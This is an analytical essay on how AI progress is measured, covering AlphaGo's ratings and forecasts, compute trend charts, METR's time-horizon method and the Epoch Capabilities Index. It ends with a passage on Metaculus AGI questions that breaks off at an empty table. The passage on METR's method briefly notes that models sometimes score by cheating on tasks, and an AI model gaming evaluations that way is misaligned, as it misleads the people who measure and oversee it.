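AlphaGo, a Go program from Google's DeepMind, is a good case for this kind of reasoning because DeepMind published unusually detailed measurements of it. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid and try to surround territory. A typical position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, compared with 35 and 80 in chess. There are therefore roughly 10^360 possible sequences of moves in Go and 10^123 in chess, so no computer can examine every sequence in either game.

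*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the two kinds of neural network that AlphaGo used to reduce its search. One kind, the policy network, gives each legal move a probability, so that the program can concentrate on a few good candidates. DeepMind trained it on nearly 30 million positions from games between strong players on KGS, an online Go server. It predicted the human's move 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best network from any other group. DeepMind then improved a copy by having it play against earlier versions of itself.

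A "value network" estimates who will win from a position, so the program doesn't have to play every line to the end. DeepMind trained this network on 30 million positions, each from a different game the improved policy network played against itself.

The program combined the networks with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that the French programmer Rémi Coulom introduced in 2006. The program simulated thousands of continuations from the current position. At each step, it gave preference to moves that had done well in earlier simulations, and added a bonus for moves that the policy network rated highly and the search had rarely tried. When a simulation reached a new position, the program averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a quick game played out from there. It then updated its estimates for all the moves that led to that position. When time ran out, it played the move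 it had explored most.

### The matches with Fan Hui and Lee Sedol

In October 2015 AlphaGo played Fan Hui, a professional who had won the last three European championships. AlphaGo won all five formal games. Fan won two of the five informal games, which allowed less time per move. As agreed beforehand, only the formal games counted.

Fan held the professional rank of 2 dan, on a scale that goes up to 9. Lee Sedol of South Korea was among the best players in the world. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat him four games to one in Seoul.

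Selective reporting could have distorted the evidence from AlphaGo's October match more than the evidence from its match with Lee. DeepMind told the public about the October match in January, after AlphaGo had won, and might have said nothing if it had lost. It announced the match with Lee in advance, so the public would have learned the result either way.

### What an Elo rating means

Programmers measure the strength of Go programs with Elo ratings, which convert a difference in points into a probability of winning. If one player is D points ahead of another, the stronger player's chance of winning a game is:

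P = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Players with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 230 points, roughly one amateur rank (dan) on KGS, raises the stronger player's chance to 79%. With a lead of 800 points, the formula becomes 1 ÷ (1 + 10^−2), or about 99%, so the weaker player should win about one game in a hundred. Silver and colleagues print the formula with the constant e instead of the usual 10, but their example of 230 points and 79% works only with 10.

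Only differences between ratings matter in this system, so DeepMind had to fix the scale at one point. It used Fan Hui's existing rating of 2908. The programs had played thousands of simulated positions but only ten games against Fan, and only those ten games connect their ratings to human ones. AlphaGo won eight of them, which fits its rating of 3140, but luck could easily have moved that rating by a hundred points. Comparisons between programs are based on far more games.

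### Brundage's adjustments

The day before the match with Lee began, the policy researcher Miles Brundage argued in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016) that people should account for the hardware, data and effort behind AlphaGo's achievement before drawing conclusions about the pace of AI progress.

Hardware made a large difference to AlphaGo's strength. DeepMind tested the same program on machines of different sizes. Its rating rose from 2181 with 48 ordinary processors (CPUs) and one graphics processor (GPU) to 3168 with 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs. Among human players, that gain of nearly 1,000 points, all of it from hardware, is the difference between amateur and professional strength. The strongest rivals in DeepMind's tournament were Coulom's program Crazy Stone, rated 1929 on 32 CPUs, and Zen, rated 1888 on eight. Neither used a GPU. Brundage concluded that AlphaGo would have been only slightly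 ahead of them on comparable hardware.

That conclusion is a little too strong. Even with one GPU, AlphaGo was 252 points ahead of Crazy Stone, enough to win about 81% of games. Most of the gain from hardware came from going from one GPU to eight in a single machine, which added 709 points. Moving to the cluster added only 278 more. A laboratory with AlphaGo's networks and one expensive computer could therefore have had a program far stronger than any rival. DeepMind also says it ran each rival on the best hardware that program supported. Crazy Stone and Zen used less hardware partly because nobody had written versions that could use more.

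Brundage's second adjustment was for data. AlphaGo had learned from 160,000 human games, and he thought a program that could manage without them would be more impressive. In October 2017 DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) reports that it won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, that May. Outside teams later rebuilt AlphaGo Zero. Human games had helped DeepMind get started but weren't necessary for strong play.

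Effort is the hardest of the three to measure. Between 15 and 20 people worked on AlphaGo, including experts in computer Go, while Facebook had one or two people on its program. We should expect a large and talented team to make progress on a problem that hobbyists and small groups had worked on before. AlphaGo is therefore better evidence of what happened when a rich company decided to work on a Go program than of how fast Go programs were improving in general.

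Brundage also made a forecast by extending the relation between GPUs and rating in DeepMind's tests to the five minutes or so per move that AlphaGo would have against Lee. That put AlphaGo at about 3500, roughly Lee's level, assuming no improvement to the program. He gave AlphaGo "a very good chance" of winning and wrote that a win should raise confidence that its methods keep improving with more hardware. Writing this before the match made it harder for him to decide afterwards that the result had been obvious.

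### Did AlphaGo come a decade early?

DeepMind's AlphaGo paper says that experts had thought a win over a professional at Go was "at least a decade away". The company's researchers still give this account. In an anniversary podcast quoted by ITPro, Thore Graepel, who worked on AlphaGo, said that "nobody was expecting it to be solved any time soon".

The paper cites three works for the claim, but two date from 2000 and 2002. A forecast of "at least a decade" made in 2002 means 2012 or later, which is consistent with a win in 2015. The third is a *Wired* article from May 2014, in which Coulom guessed that a program would beat a top player without a handicap in "maybe ten years", adding that he didn't like making predictions. AlphaGo beat Lee less than two years later, about eight years earlier than Coulom had guessed.

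Other forecasts lead to very different answers. In 1997 the *New York Times* suggested that Go might take computers a hundred years or more, according to *Notch one more for computers*. By that standard, AlphaGo was some eighty years early. But in 2011 the Japanese programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in program strength and predicted that computers would overtake the best humans in about four years. If the match with Lee marks that moment, AlphaGo was about a year late. Michael Bowling, whose group had built a program that plays one form of poker almost perfectly, told Brundage in early 2015 that computers would reach that point in five years at most.

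Brundage accuses people who call AlphaGo a shock of choosing convenient forecasts, and he has a point, since nobody had surveyed experts properly. But the same objection applies to Yamashita's extrapolation, which is famous because it was nearly right. Brundage himself notes that progress slowed after 2011, so Yamashita would probably have chosen a later date if he had repeated the extrapolation in 2014.

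The rival programs are better evidence because their strength is on record. *Computers are very good at the game of Go* reports that Zen rose from 1 dan on KGS in 2009 to 5 dan in 2012, a level that only about a hundred active tournament players in the United States clearly exceeded. In January 2016 an experimental version of Zen with neural networks briefly reached 7 dan. Facebook's program darkforest gained two or three ranks in a few months and reached 5 dan. MIT Technology Review's *How Facebook's AI Researchers Built a Game-Changing Go Engine*, which covered an early version of darkforest, suggested that humans might be about to lose their lead at Go. Neural networks were clearly improving Go programs outside DeepMind too.

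AlphaGo's rivals were still well behind. *Zen beats pro with 2 stones handicap, another at EGC?*, a forum post by a player called Uberdude, reports that after AlphaGo's victories Zen beat a 6-dan professional, but with a two-stone head start. It was the first commercial program to do so. The list of games at computer-go.info shows that Zen was playing professionals on even terms by August 2017. That suggests AlphaGo was perhaps one or two years ahead. Zen's developers would probably have needed longer without AlphaGo's published methods, but it is hard to believe they would have needed ten years.

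The choice of forecast has a large effect on the Bayesian calculation, so two sensible people could learn very different amounts from the same match. To use invented percentages, suppose that AlphaGo had a 60% chance of beating Lee by March 2016 if progress was fast. Someone who relied on Coulom's forecast might put the chance at only 10% if progress was slow. The likelihood ratio is then 6, and belief in fast progress rises from 50% to 86%. Someone who had followed Zen and darkforest, and knew that Google had joined in, might put the chance under slow progress at 40%. The ratio is then 1.5, and belief in fast progress rises only from 50% to 60%.

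### AI Impacts' study of discontinuities

A more systematic way to judge surprise is to ask how often technologies make sudden jumps. AI Impacts (2015), a research group that studies the future of AI, collected historical cases in a study it updated until 2021. For each technology, it chose a measure of performance and gathered past records. It then extended the earlier trend to calculate how many years of progress at the old rate a new record represented. It called a record a discontinuity if it represented at least ten years of progress, and a large discontinuity if it represented at least a hundred.

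The first transatlantic telegraph cable, laid in 1858, sped up messages across the ocean by about as much as 2,000 years of progress at the earlier rate would have. Nuclear weapons increased the energy per weight of explosive by about as much as 7,000 years would have. Of the 38 measures in the study's table, 20 showed at least one discontinuity, and 12 showed a large one that didn't depend much on how the researchers drew the trend.

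These shares can't serve as the normal rate of jumps, because AI Impacts looked for technologies that seemed likely to have jumped. It treats its figures as a loose upper limit for similar trends and warns that its data probably contain many minor errors.

Neither of the AI landmarks in the study qualifies. AlexNet cut the ImageNet error rate by about 10.5 percentage points in a year, after a fall of 2.4 points the year before. That is a little over four years' progress at the old rate, though two earlier contests are very weak evidence of a trend. The four-year jump in chess ratings in 2008 may be partly due to hardware, since AI Impacts notes that the Swedish testers moved some programs to much faster computers at the same time as a strong new program appeared. Brundage found the same problem of separating the effects of software and hardware in AlphaGo.

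Go is not among the study's completed cases. Grace, one of its main researchers, later estimated that Go programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner to superhuman level, which she says they reached in 2017. Slow progress over decades could still include a jump near the end, so her estimate doesn't settle whether AlphaGo was one.

We can apply the method to Zen's ranks. Zen gained four ranks between 2009 and 2012 but only about one more by 2015. The table below converts AlphaGo's lead over Zen into years of progress at three past rates, with 230 Elo points counted as one rank.

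| AlphaGo's hardware | Lead over Zen (Elo) | Years at the 2009–2012 rate | Years at the 2009–2015 rate | Years at the 2012–2015 rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 CPUs, 1 GPU | 293 | 1 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 48 CPUs, 8 GPUs | 1,002 | 3 | 5 | 13 |
| 1,202 CPUs, 176 GPUs | 1,252 | 4 | 6.5 | 16 |

AlphaGo was a discontinuity by AI Impacts' standard only if the slow years just before it are the right baseline and the extra hardware counts. The calculation is rough because it relies on one rival program and on a conversion between ranks and points that DeepMind calls approximate. But the uncertainty about the baseline is much larger than the likely error in the ratings.

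Broader records of Go programs don't settle the choice. Yamashita's *CGOS max rating graph* (2020) plots the best ratings from a server where Go programs play one another. He saw slow progress up to 2012 and a "big jump" in 2016. But the server was closed from 2012 to 2015, so the graph would show a jump even if programs had improved steadily. The other long record, computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, uses games against humans, but the hardware ranges from two-core laptops in 2014 to AlphaGo's cluster a year later.

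### Does AlphaGo show that AI advances in jumps?

The dispute matters because a field that advances in jumps gives little warning before a dangerous or valuable ability appears. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects such jumps, uses AlphaGo as evidence. In a passage quoted by Issawiki, he says AlphaGo added very little to existing AI technology, "and yet it broke trends on Go performance". Neural networks, tree search and self-play all existed before AlphaGo. He argues that a program with 19 of the 20 necessary ideas need not be 95% as capable as one with all 20. Steady progress on the ideas could therefore give little sign of a sudden rise in what the finished system can do.

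The argument still holds after some of Brundage's adjustments. Even if more hardware and a bigger team were enough to take Go programs from strong amateur to world champion in a short time, people who had watched only the earlier programs would have been surprised. Whether the jump came from a new idea or a large budget matters little to someone worried about warning time.

Prior investment matters when using the result in Go to predict progress in other abilities. Go had attracted little money before DeepMind arrived, so one company could leap ahead by spending more. There is less room for that on a problem where several rich companies already compete. We can't test whether Go would have shown a jump at all if there had been an economic reason to work on it earlier, a question raised on Issawiki.

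Issawiki summarises a different objection from the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks a jump at Go would prove little because Go is a narrow skill. He compares general ability to the success of a city or a country, which depends on doing many things well, and one improvement rarely transforms all of them at once.

In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts considers a similar argument about AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program that mastered several games. The group says one jump among many areas of recent AI progress would not raise the expected number of jumps very much, which is the selection effect again. It would take the argument more seriously if the jump were real and people had already been trying to improve that measure. Programmers had been working on Go since 1968, so AlphaGo meets the condition about prior effort, but whether its jump was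 real depends on the baseline.

DeepMind's own tests show some of the steps that Yudkowsky says were missing from the graph. The complete program, running on one machine, was rated 2890. Without the value network it was rated 2416, still well ahead of Crazy Stone. In 2014, members of the same team published an earlier network that won 11% of its games against Pachi, an open-source program, without searching ahead. AlphaGo's improved policy network won 85% under the same restriction. These figures suggest that AlphaGo's strength came from several large improvements rather than one. They don't show how quickly the improvements were made, because DeepMind produced the weaker versions by removing parts from the finished program. Dated ratings of the versions it built between 2014 and 2015 would show that, but the paper doesn't give them.

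## How do trend charts turn separate systems into a rate?

AlphaGo was a year late or eight years early, depending on the forecast people compared it with. A trend chart replaces such forecasts with a record of many systems. Its maker chooses the systems, plots each one by date and score, and draws the line closest to the points. The slope is the rate of progress. Each step involves choices, and different reasonable choices can change the rate by a factor of two.

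### From points to a doubling time

Most of these charts use a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances represent equal multiples. Going from one minute to two takes up as much space as going from one hour to two. A quantity that keeps doubling in the same period therefore makes a straight line, and the doubling time tells us how steep the line is. For two points, the formula is:

doubling time = time between the points ÷ log₂(later score ÷ earlier score)

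The number of doublings between two scores is the base-2 logarithm of their ratio. A score that rises eightfold has doubled three times, so if the rise took 300 days, the doubling time is 100 days. When there are more than two points, a computer fits a line to the logarithms of the scores and calculates the doubling time from its slope.

Small differences in doubling time soon produce large differences in growth. In one year, a quantity grows twofold if it doubles every 12 months, fourfold if it doubles every six months, and 16-fold if it doubles every three months.

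### OpenAI's "AI and Compute"

The best-known early chart of this kind appeared in OpenAI's *AI and compute* (May 2018). It reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold in total. Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, would have given a sevenfold increase. AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) preserves OpenAI's original wording, which used an 18-month doubling time for Moore's law and gave a 12-fold increase.

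OpenAI measured compute in petaflop/s-days, each equal to a thousand trillion operations per second for a day, or about 10²⁰ operations. For AlexNet, OpenAI multiplied the number of graphics chips (two) by the peak speed of each chip, the training time (five and a half days) and one third, its guess at the fraction of peak speed the chips reached. This came to 0.0058 petaflop/s-days, while counting the operations in the network directly gave 0.0054. OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, which is accurate enough for a chart that covers a 300,000-fold range.

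The choice of systems mattered more than these errors. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, the text that accompanies the chart, explains that the company picked results that were "relatively well known", used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough information for an estimate. The Transformer used too little compute to qualify. It took 0.089 petaflop/s-days in 2017, about 15 times as much as AlexNet five years earlier, and a line between the two would have a doubling time of more than a year. OpenAI listed it in an appendix of important results that used modest amounts of compute. The chart therefore showed the famous systems that used the most compute rather than the most important systems.

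AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that learned without human games, was the highest point on the chart. It used roughly 1,700 petaflop/s-days of compute, 300,000 times as much as AlexNet. The next largest system for which OpenAI published its calculation is Google's translation network of 2016, at 79 petaflop/s-days. The line from AlexNet to the translation network already has a doubling time of about 3.5 months, and AlphaGo Zero kept this steep trend going for another year. If the record had stayed at 79 until October 2017, the doubling time would have been about 4.4 months, and compute would have grown six- or sevenfold a year rather than more than tenfold.

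Growth in the record then almost stopped for a while. GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, took only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. The 2018 trend implied a more than 500-fold increase between the two.

Some readers had expected cost to slow the growth. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, argued that experiments growing at this rate would soon become unaffordable, and *On AI and Compute* reports that Garfinkel, another early critic, reached the same conclusion. OpenAI thought absolute limits were far away, since the largest runs used hardware worth a few million dollars and the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware. But at constant chip prices, a tenfold increase each year would have turned a $5 million machine into a $1 trillion one in a little over five years.

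Jaime Sevilla and colleagues corrected the estimate in 2022 using a larger collection of systems. Cottier and colleagues cite their finding that the average training compute of notable systems grew about 4,000-fold in six years, doubling every six months. That is fourfold growth a year rather than tenfold, but still much faster than Moore's law. Sevilla and colleagues also used a separate trend line for the very large company systems that appeared from late 2015, because those systems used 10 to 100 times as much compute as the rest.

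Compute is also an input, so it doesn't directly measure what a system can do. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* estimates that AlphaZero needed only an eighth of AlphaGo Zero's compute to reach the same strength a year later, an improvement that looks like a decline on a chart of compute.

### Fame and the measured trend

Cottier and colleagues took their compute figures from Epoch AI's database, so their trends depend on which models its staff include. Models can qualify as notable through citations, cost or number of users, among other things. Liang and colleagues used a stricter list of 173 models, each of which needed at least 1,000 citations, wide acceptance among researchers, the best performance of its time and use in large projects. The list covers seven decades, but almost 80% of the models come from the last of them.

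Criteria like these create a feedback loop between fame and measured progress. A system becomes famous and enters the database, and a researcher draws a trend line through it and other famous systems. People then cite the line, often with the newest system at its end, as evidence of rapid progress. This makes the newest system more famous, while an equally good system that attracted little attention may never appear on the chart.

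The loop can also change the slope of the trend line. A cheap model from 2012 can qualify because it has had years to collect citations, but a model from last month has none and is more likely to qualify because it was expensive or had many users. A chart of training compute will then include cheap, influential systems from earlier years and mainly expensive ones from recent years. This probably makes growth look faster than it was, although nobody can tell by how much without a list of the systems left out.

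Choosing different systems from the same database gives quite different rates. The growth figures below come from Cottier and colleagues.

| Systems | Growth in training compute | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's and Meta's largest runs | 1 million-fold | 6 years | 3.6 months |
| Google's largest runs | 10 million-fold | 11 years | 5.7 months |
| Average of notable systems | 4,000-fold | 6 years | 6.0 months |

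OpenAI and Meta had the fastest growth partly because they began with small training runs and were catching up with Google. A newcomer's growth rate is therefore a poor guide to how fast the record for the largest run is rising.

Epoch AI's separate "frontier" label depends only on training compute, so it avoids the problem with citations, but developers' secrecy makes compute harder to estimate.

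### How METR measures a time horizon

The nonprofit METR produces the chart that now gets the most attention. According to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, AI companies have competed to outdo one another's scores on it. The scores are based on how long tasks take people. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model usually finishes them several times faster.

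METR needed a common scale because no single benchmark was easy enough for GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, and hard enough for the models of 2025. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how METR combined three sets of tasks and ranked the tasks by how long they take people. The easiest take a software developer between one and 30 seconds. The hardest include research problems that most experts can make progress on in eight hours.

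METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks. METR averages the successful times in a way that gives less weight to one very slow person. The model then attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it scored points by cheating.

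METR next fits a logistic curve, which describes how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. One way to write it is:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon and k controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is 50%. If k is 1, a model with a two-hour horizon has an 80% chance of completing a half-hour task and a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour task. This is why the 80% horizon, which METR also publishes, is much shorter than the 50% one.

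The curve doesn't show how much success varies among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third and failed every time at another third. Its 50% success rate was therefore largely an average of these two groups.

### A worked example

In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates, called Time Horizon 1.1, for 14 models. GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 60 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 320 minutes. GPT-4 came out on 14 March 2023 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025. Over those 986 days the horizon grew 91-fold, which is about 6.5 doublings, or one about every 151 days. The table gives doubling times for other pairs of models, calculated the same way.

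| First model | Last model | Days between | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 986 | 91-fold | 151 days |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 749 | 89-fold | 116 days |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 713 | 17-fold | 174 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 273 | 5.3-fold | 113 days |

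The November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.6 minutes, almost the same as the original. Starting the trend line with it leaves out eight months in which the score barely moved, which alone cuts the doubling time from 151 days to 116. Whoever draws the line can therefore show acceleration by starting just after a flat stretch, or steady progress by including it.

METR's own fits use more models and show the same effect. The doubling time is 196 days for the whole period from 2019, 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. At those rates, the horizon would grow about fourfold, sevenfold or 17-fold in a year. Progress may have sped up, but the shorter windows contain fewer models, so each model has more influence on the line.

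The estimates for individual models are uncertain too. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. With those values in the last row of the table, the doubling time could be anywhere from 76 to 182 days. In the first row, the range is only 128 to 176 days, because the same error is spread over more doublings. A longer window therefore gives a steadier rate but is slower to show a change of pace.

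In August 2025, Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated a doubling time of about 135 days for that year, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. He concluded that progress was perhaps 50% faster than before, without any very large jumps. Five months later, the trend line on METR's old set of tasks gave a doubling time of 109 days for all models since 2024, shorter than either of Greenblatt's recent figures. Most of the models were the same, but the line now included the strong releases of late 2025.

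### Changes to the tasks and the March 2026 correction

METR also changed its tasks for the new estimates of January 2026, adding 73, removing 15 and revising 53, partly because some had been confusing or easy to cheat on. On the old set, GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes, which gives a doubling time of 172 days, compared with 151 days on the new set. The models were the same, so the difference comes entirely from how METR measured them. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, and it accepts the change in the trend because it considers the new set better overall.

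On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a setting that stops a fitted curve from following its data too closely. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* reports that the correction lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. If Claude Opus 4.5 lost the full 20% and the earlier models stayed the same, the doubling time between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 would rise from 151 days to 159, and the doubling time between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5 would rise from 113 days to 130. The correction weakened the case for acceleration more than the case for rapid growth over the whole period.

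A harder problem was that few tasks were still hard enough for the best models to fail. Only 31 tasks in the January set take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of them, relying on estimates for the rest. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the set "nearly saturated", and in May METR began warning that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

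Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that its estimated horizon of 12 hours was double that of GPT-5.2, released two months earlier, which encouraged talk of acceleration. But METR's interval for the new model ran from five hours to 66, so its horizon could have been slightly shorter than the estimate for GPT-5.2 or 11 times as long. METR described the result as "extremely noisy," and David Rein of METR stressed that this was meant literally.

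### Is human time a good measure of difficulty?

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus praises METR for building its tasks carefully but considers the chart's premise flawed. He objects to ranking problems by how long an expert takes to solve them. A long task may be hard because it requires a good idea, or it may just require a lot of typing, which could be easy for a machine.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin notes that the tasks are scored automatically, involve no other people and rarely penalize mistakes. He also argues that the human times come from a small and biased sample of METR's peers. METR accepts that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work. It also says a two-hour task is one that a new employee or freelancer could finish in two hours, while someone who already knows the project might need much less.

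These objections weaken claims about how long a task AI can complete more than claims about how fast that length is growing. If METR overestimates every human time by a factor of three, every horizon is three times too long, but the doubling time stays the same. The doubling time is wrong only if the proportional error changes with task length, for example if AI does unusually well on the kinds of long task that are easy to score automatically.

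The measured rate of progress can also depend on the test conditions. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* used a similar method on models that had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Under this restriction, GPT-5.5 had a horizon of only about three minutes, and the best horizon had doubled about once a year since 2019. Using data up to April 2026, the paper predicted a horizon of about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* then put Astra at 15 to 40 minutes in 2026, well above what the earlier trend implied for that year, though the model had nearly exhausted the test.

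METR has also tried a scale based on money. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an AI agent and a human expert produce the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial in which AI models tried to speed up the training of a small language model. Each 1% improvement by people had taken about $2,500 worth of labour. Six AI models had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300, and the best improved the speed by about 1.5%. This measure allows for partial success, but METR considers the estimate of human cost very uncertain.

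### METR's November 2026 update

METR released a new version of its time-horizon chart on 20 November 2026, after adding much longer tasks and some with no clear right answer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) accompanied the chart. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months (110 days). That is longer than January's 89 days for models since 2024, but the tasks have changed again, so the difference doesn't show that progress slowed.

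The results were much weaker where success depended on judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train models on huge numbers of coding and mathematics problems because a computer can check the answers, but it can't check whether a research question is promising in the same way. The steep line therefore describes the kind of work that is easiest to train for and to measure.

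### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) so that it doesn't rely on one set of tasks. The calculation estimates a difficulty for each benchmark and an ability for each model by finding the values that best explain all the known scores. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can be compared if other models' scores link the benchmarks they were tested on. When models reach the top of an old benchmark, harder ones can extend the scale.

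The drawback is that an ECI point, unlike a minute or a percentage of correct answers, has no everyday meaning. A single average can also hide that a model is excellent at mathematics and poor at something else. Steady exponential progress appears on the index as a steady gain in points, so people state its trend in points per year rather than as a doubling time.

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* describes a rule of thumb that allows a rough comparison of the two charts, in which five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% time horizon. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's internal version shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). At five points per doubling, these rates imply doubling times of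 about 130 and 111 days, close to METR's. The agreement is less impressive than it looks because the rule of thumb comes from models that METR had already measured.

Anthropic's internal version of the index suggests a sharper change. METR examined the company's data in autumn 2026 and found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, quotes the findings at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR thinks Anthropic's use of AI in research probably accounts for most of the present acceleration. Naam replies that part of the company's public gains came from catching up with rivals, and cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending explains much of the speed-up. Outsiders can't settle the matter because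 Anthropic removed from the public report most of the evidence METR found most informative.

### Naam's comparison with real work

In the same November 2026 essay, Ramez Naam argues that benchmark charts greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. He uses figures that OpenAI and Google published on tasks their own staff had given to AI. From these, he calculates that the models could handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with an 80% success rate. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for impossible requests and faulty tools. Horizons projected from ECI scores were 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure.

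Some of this gap was predictable. METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam notes that an expert who knows the work may be up to ten times faster. A full tenfold difference would reduce the gap at OpenAI from 33-fold to about threefold. The rest could come from the messiness of real work, which METR's tasks largely leave out.

If real-world performance grows as fast as benchmark performance, a 33-fold gap puts it only about five doublings behind, or a year and a half at METR's latest rate. Naam's more important claim is therefore that real-world performance is growing far more slowly. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much less between June and October than METR's trend implies.

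The answer depends partly on the success rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, its agents' success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If we treat the two groups as tasks of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours and fit METR's type of curve, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes to 2 hours and 13 minutes, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. The calculation is crude, especially at 80%, where it extends the curve far below the shortest tasks in the data. But it suggests that Naam is right about reliable performance, and that the length of tasks AI can complete some of the time has grown at a pace fairly close to METR's.

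OpenAI's figures also have a selection problem, because staff decide what to give to the agents. OpenAI warns that the mix of tasks may have changed as the models improved, iXBT reports. The success rate would understate the improvement if staff started handing over harder work, and overstate it if they learned to avoid tasks on which AI fails. The mix matters because the agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. METR's tasks don't have this problem, because every model gets the same ones until METR changes the set.

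## Do forecasts move after landmark systems, and have they been right?

People turn a doubling time into a forecast by extending the trend and naming a date. Forecasting websites and surveys of researchers have recorded predicted dates for years, so we can compare them with the releases of landmark systems. Some forecasts have moved by decades, but we can rarely attribute a move to one system.

### Two questions on Metaculus

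Metaculus is a website where anyone can forecast future events. It combines the forecasts into a community median that gives more weight to recent ones. Since 2020 it has hosted two questions about when AGI will arrive. Each defines AGI as a single, publicly announced system that passes four tests.

The easier question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, opened in January 2020. A weakly general system has to:

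- pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a human in conversation, at the level of the Loebner Prize, an old chatbot contest;
- score at least 90% on a hard set of Winograd schemas, which ask what a pronoun in a sentence refers to;
- do as well as the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, working from images of the pages;
- explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play.

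The harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, opened that August. Manifold, a prediction market, has a copy with the same title and criteria. The Turing test now lasts two hours, includes images and sound, and has judges who try to expose the machine. The system must also assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, average 90% on MMLU (an exam covering 57 subjects) with at least 75% in every subject, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt.

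Neither list matches what most people mean by AGI. A system could pass all eight tests and still be unable to do most jobs, or it could fail because nobody had given it the model car that one test requires.

The early medians for the harder question are uncertain because sources disagree. Readers noted a median of 2032 in August 2020, when the question had just opened, and 2047 in October 2021. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, gives an early median 50 years away. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reports mid-2057 for the spring of 2022 and October 2031 a year later. Chris_Leong (2023) recorded similar values for March 2023 in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*. Most of the later readings in the table come from stored copies of the Metaculus pages.

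| Reading | Weak AGI | General AGI | Recent landmark | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
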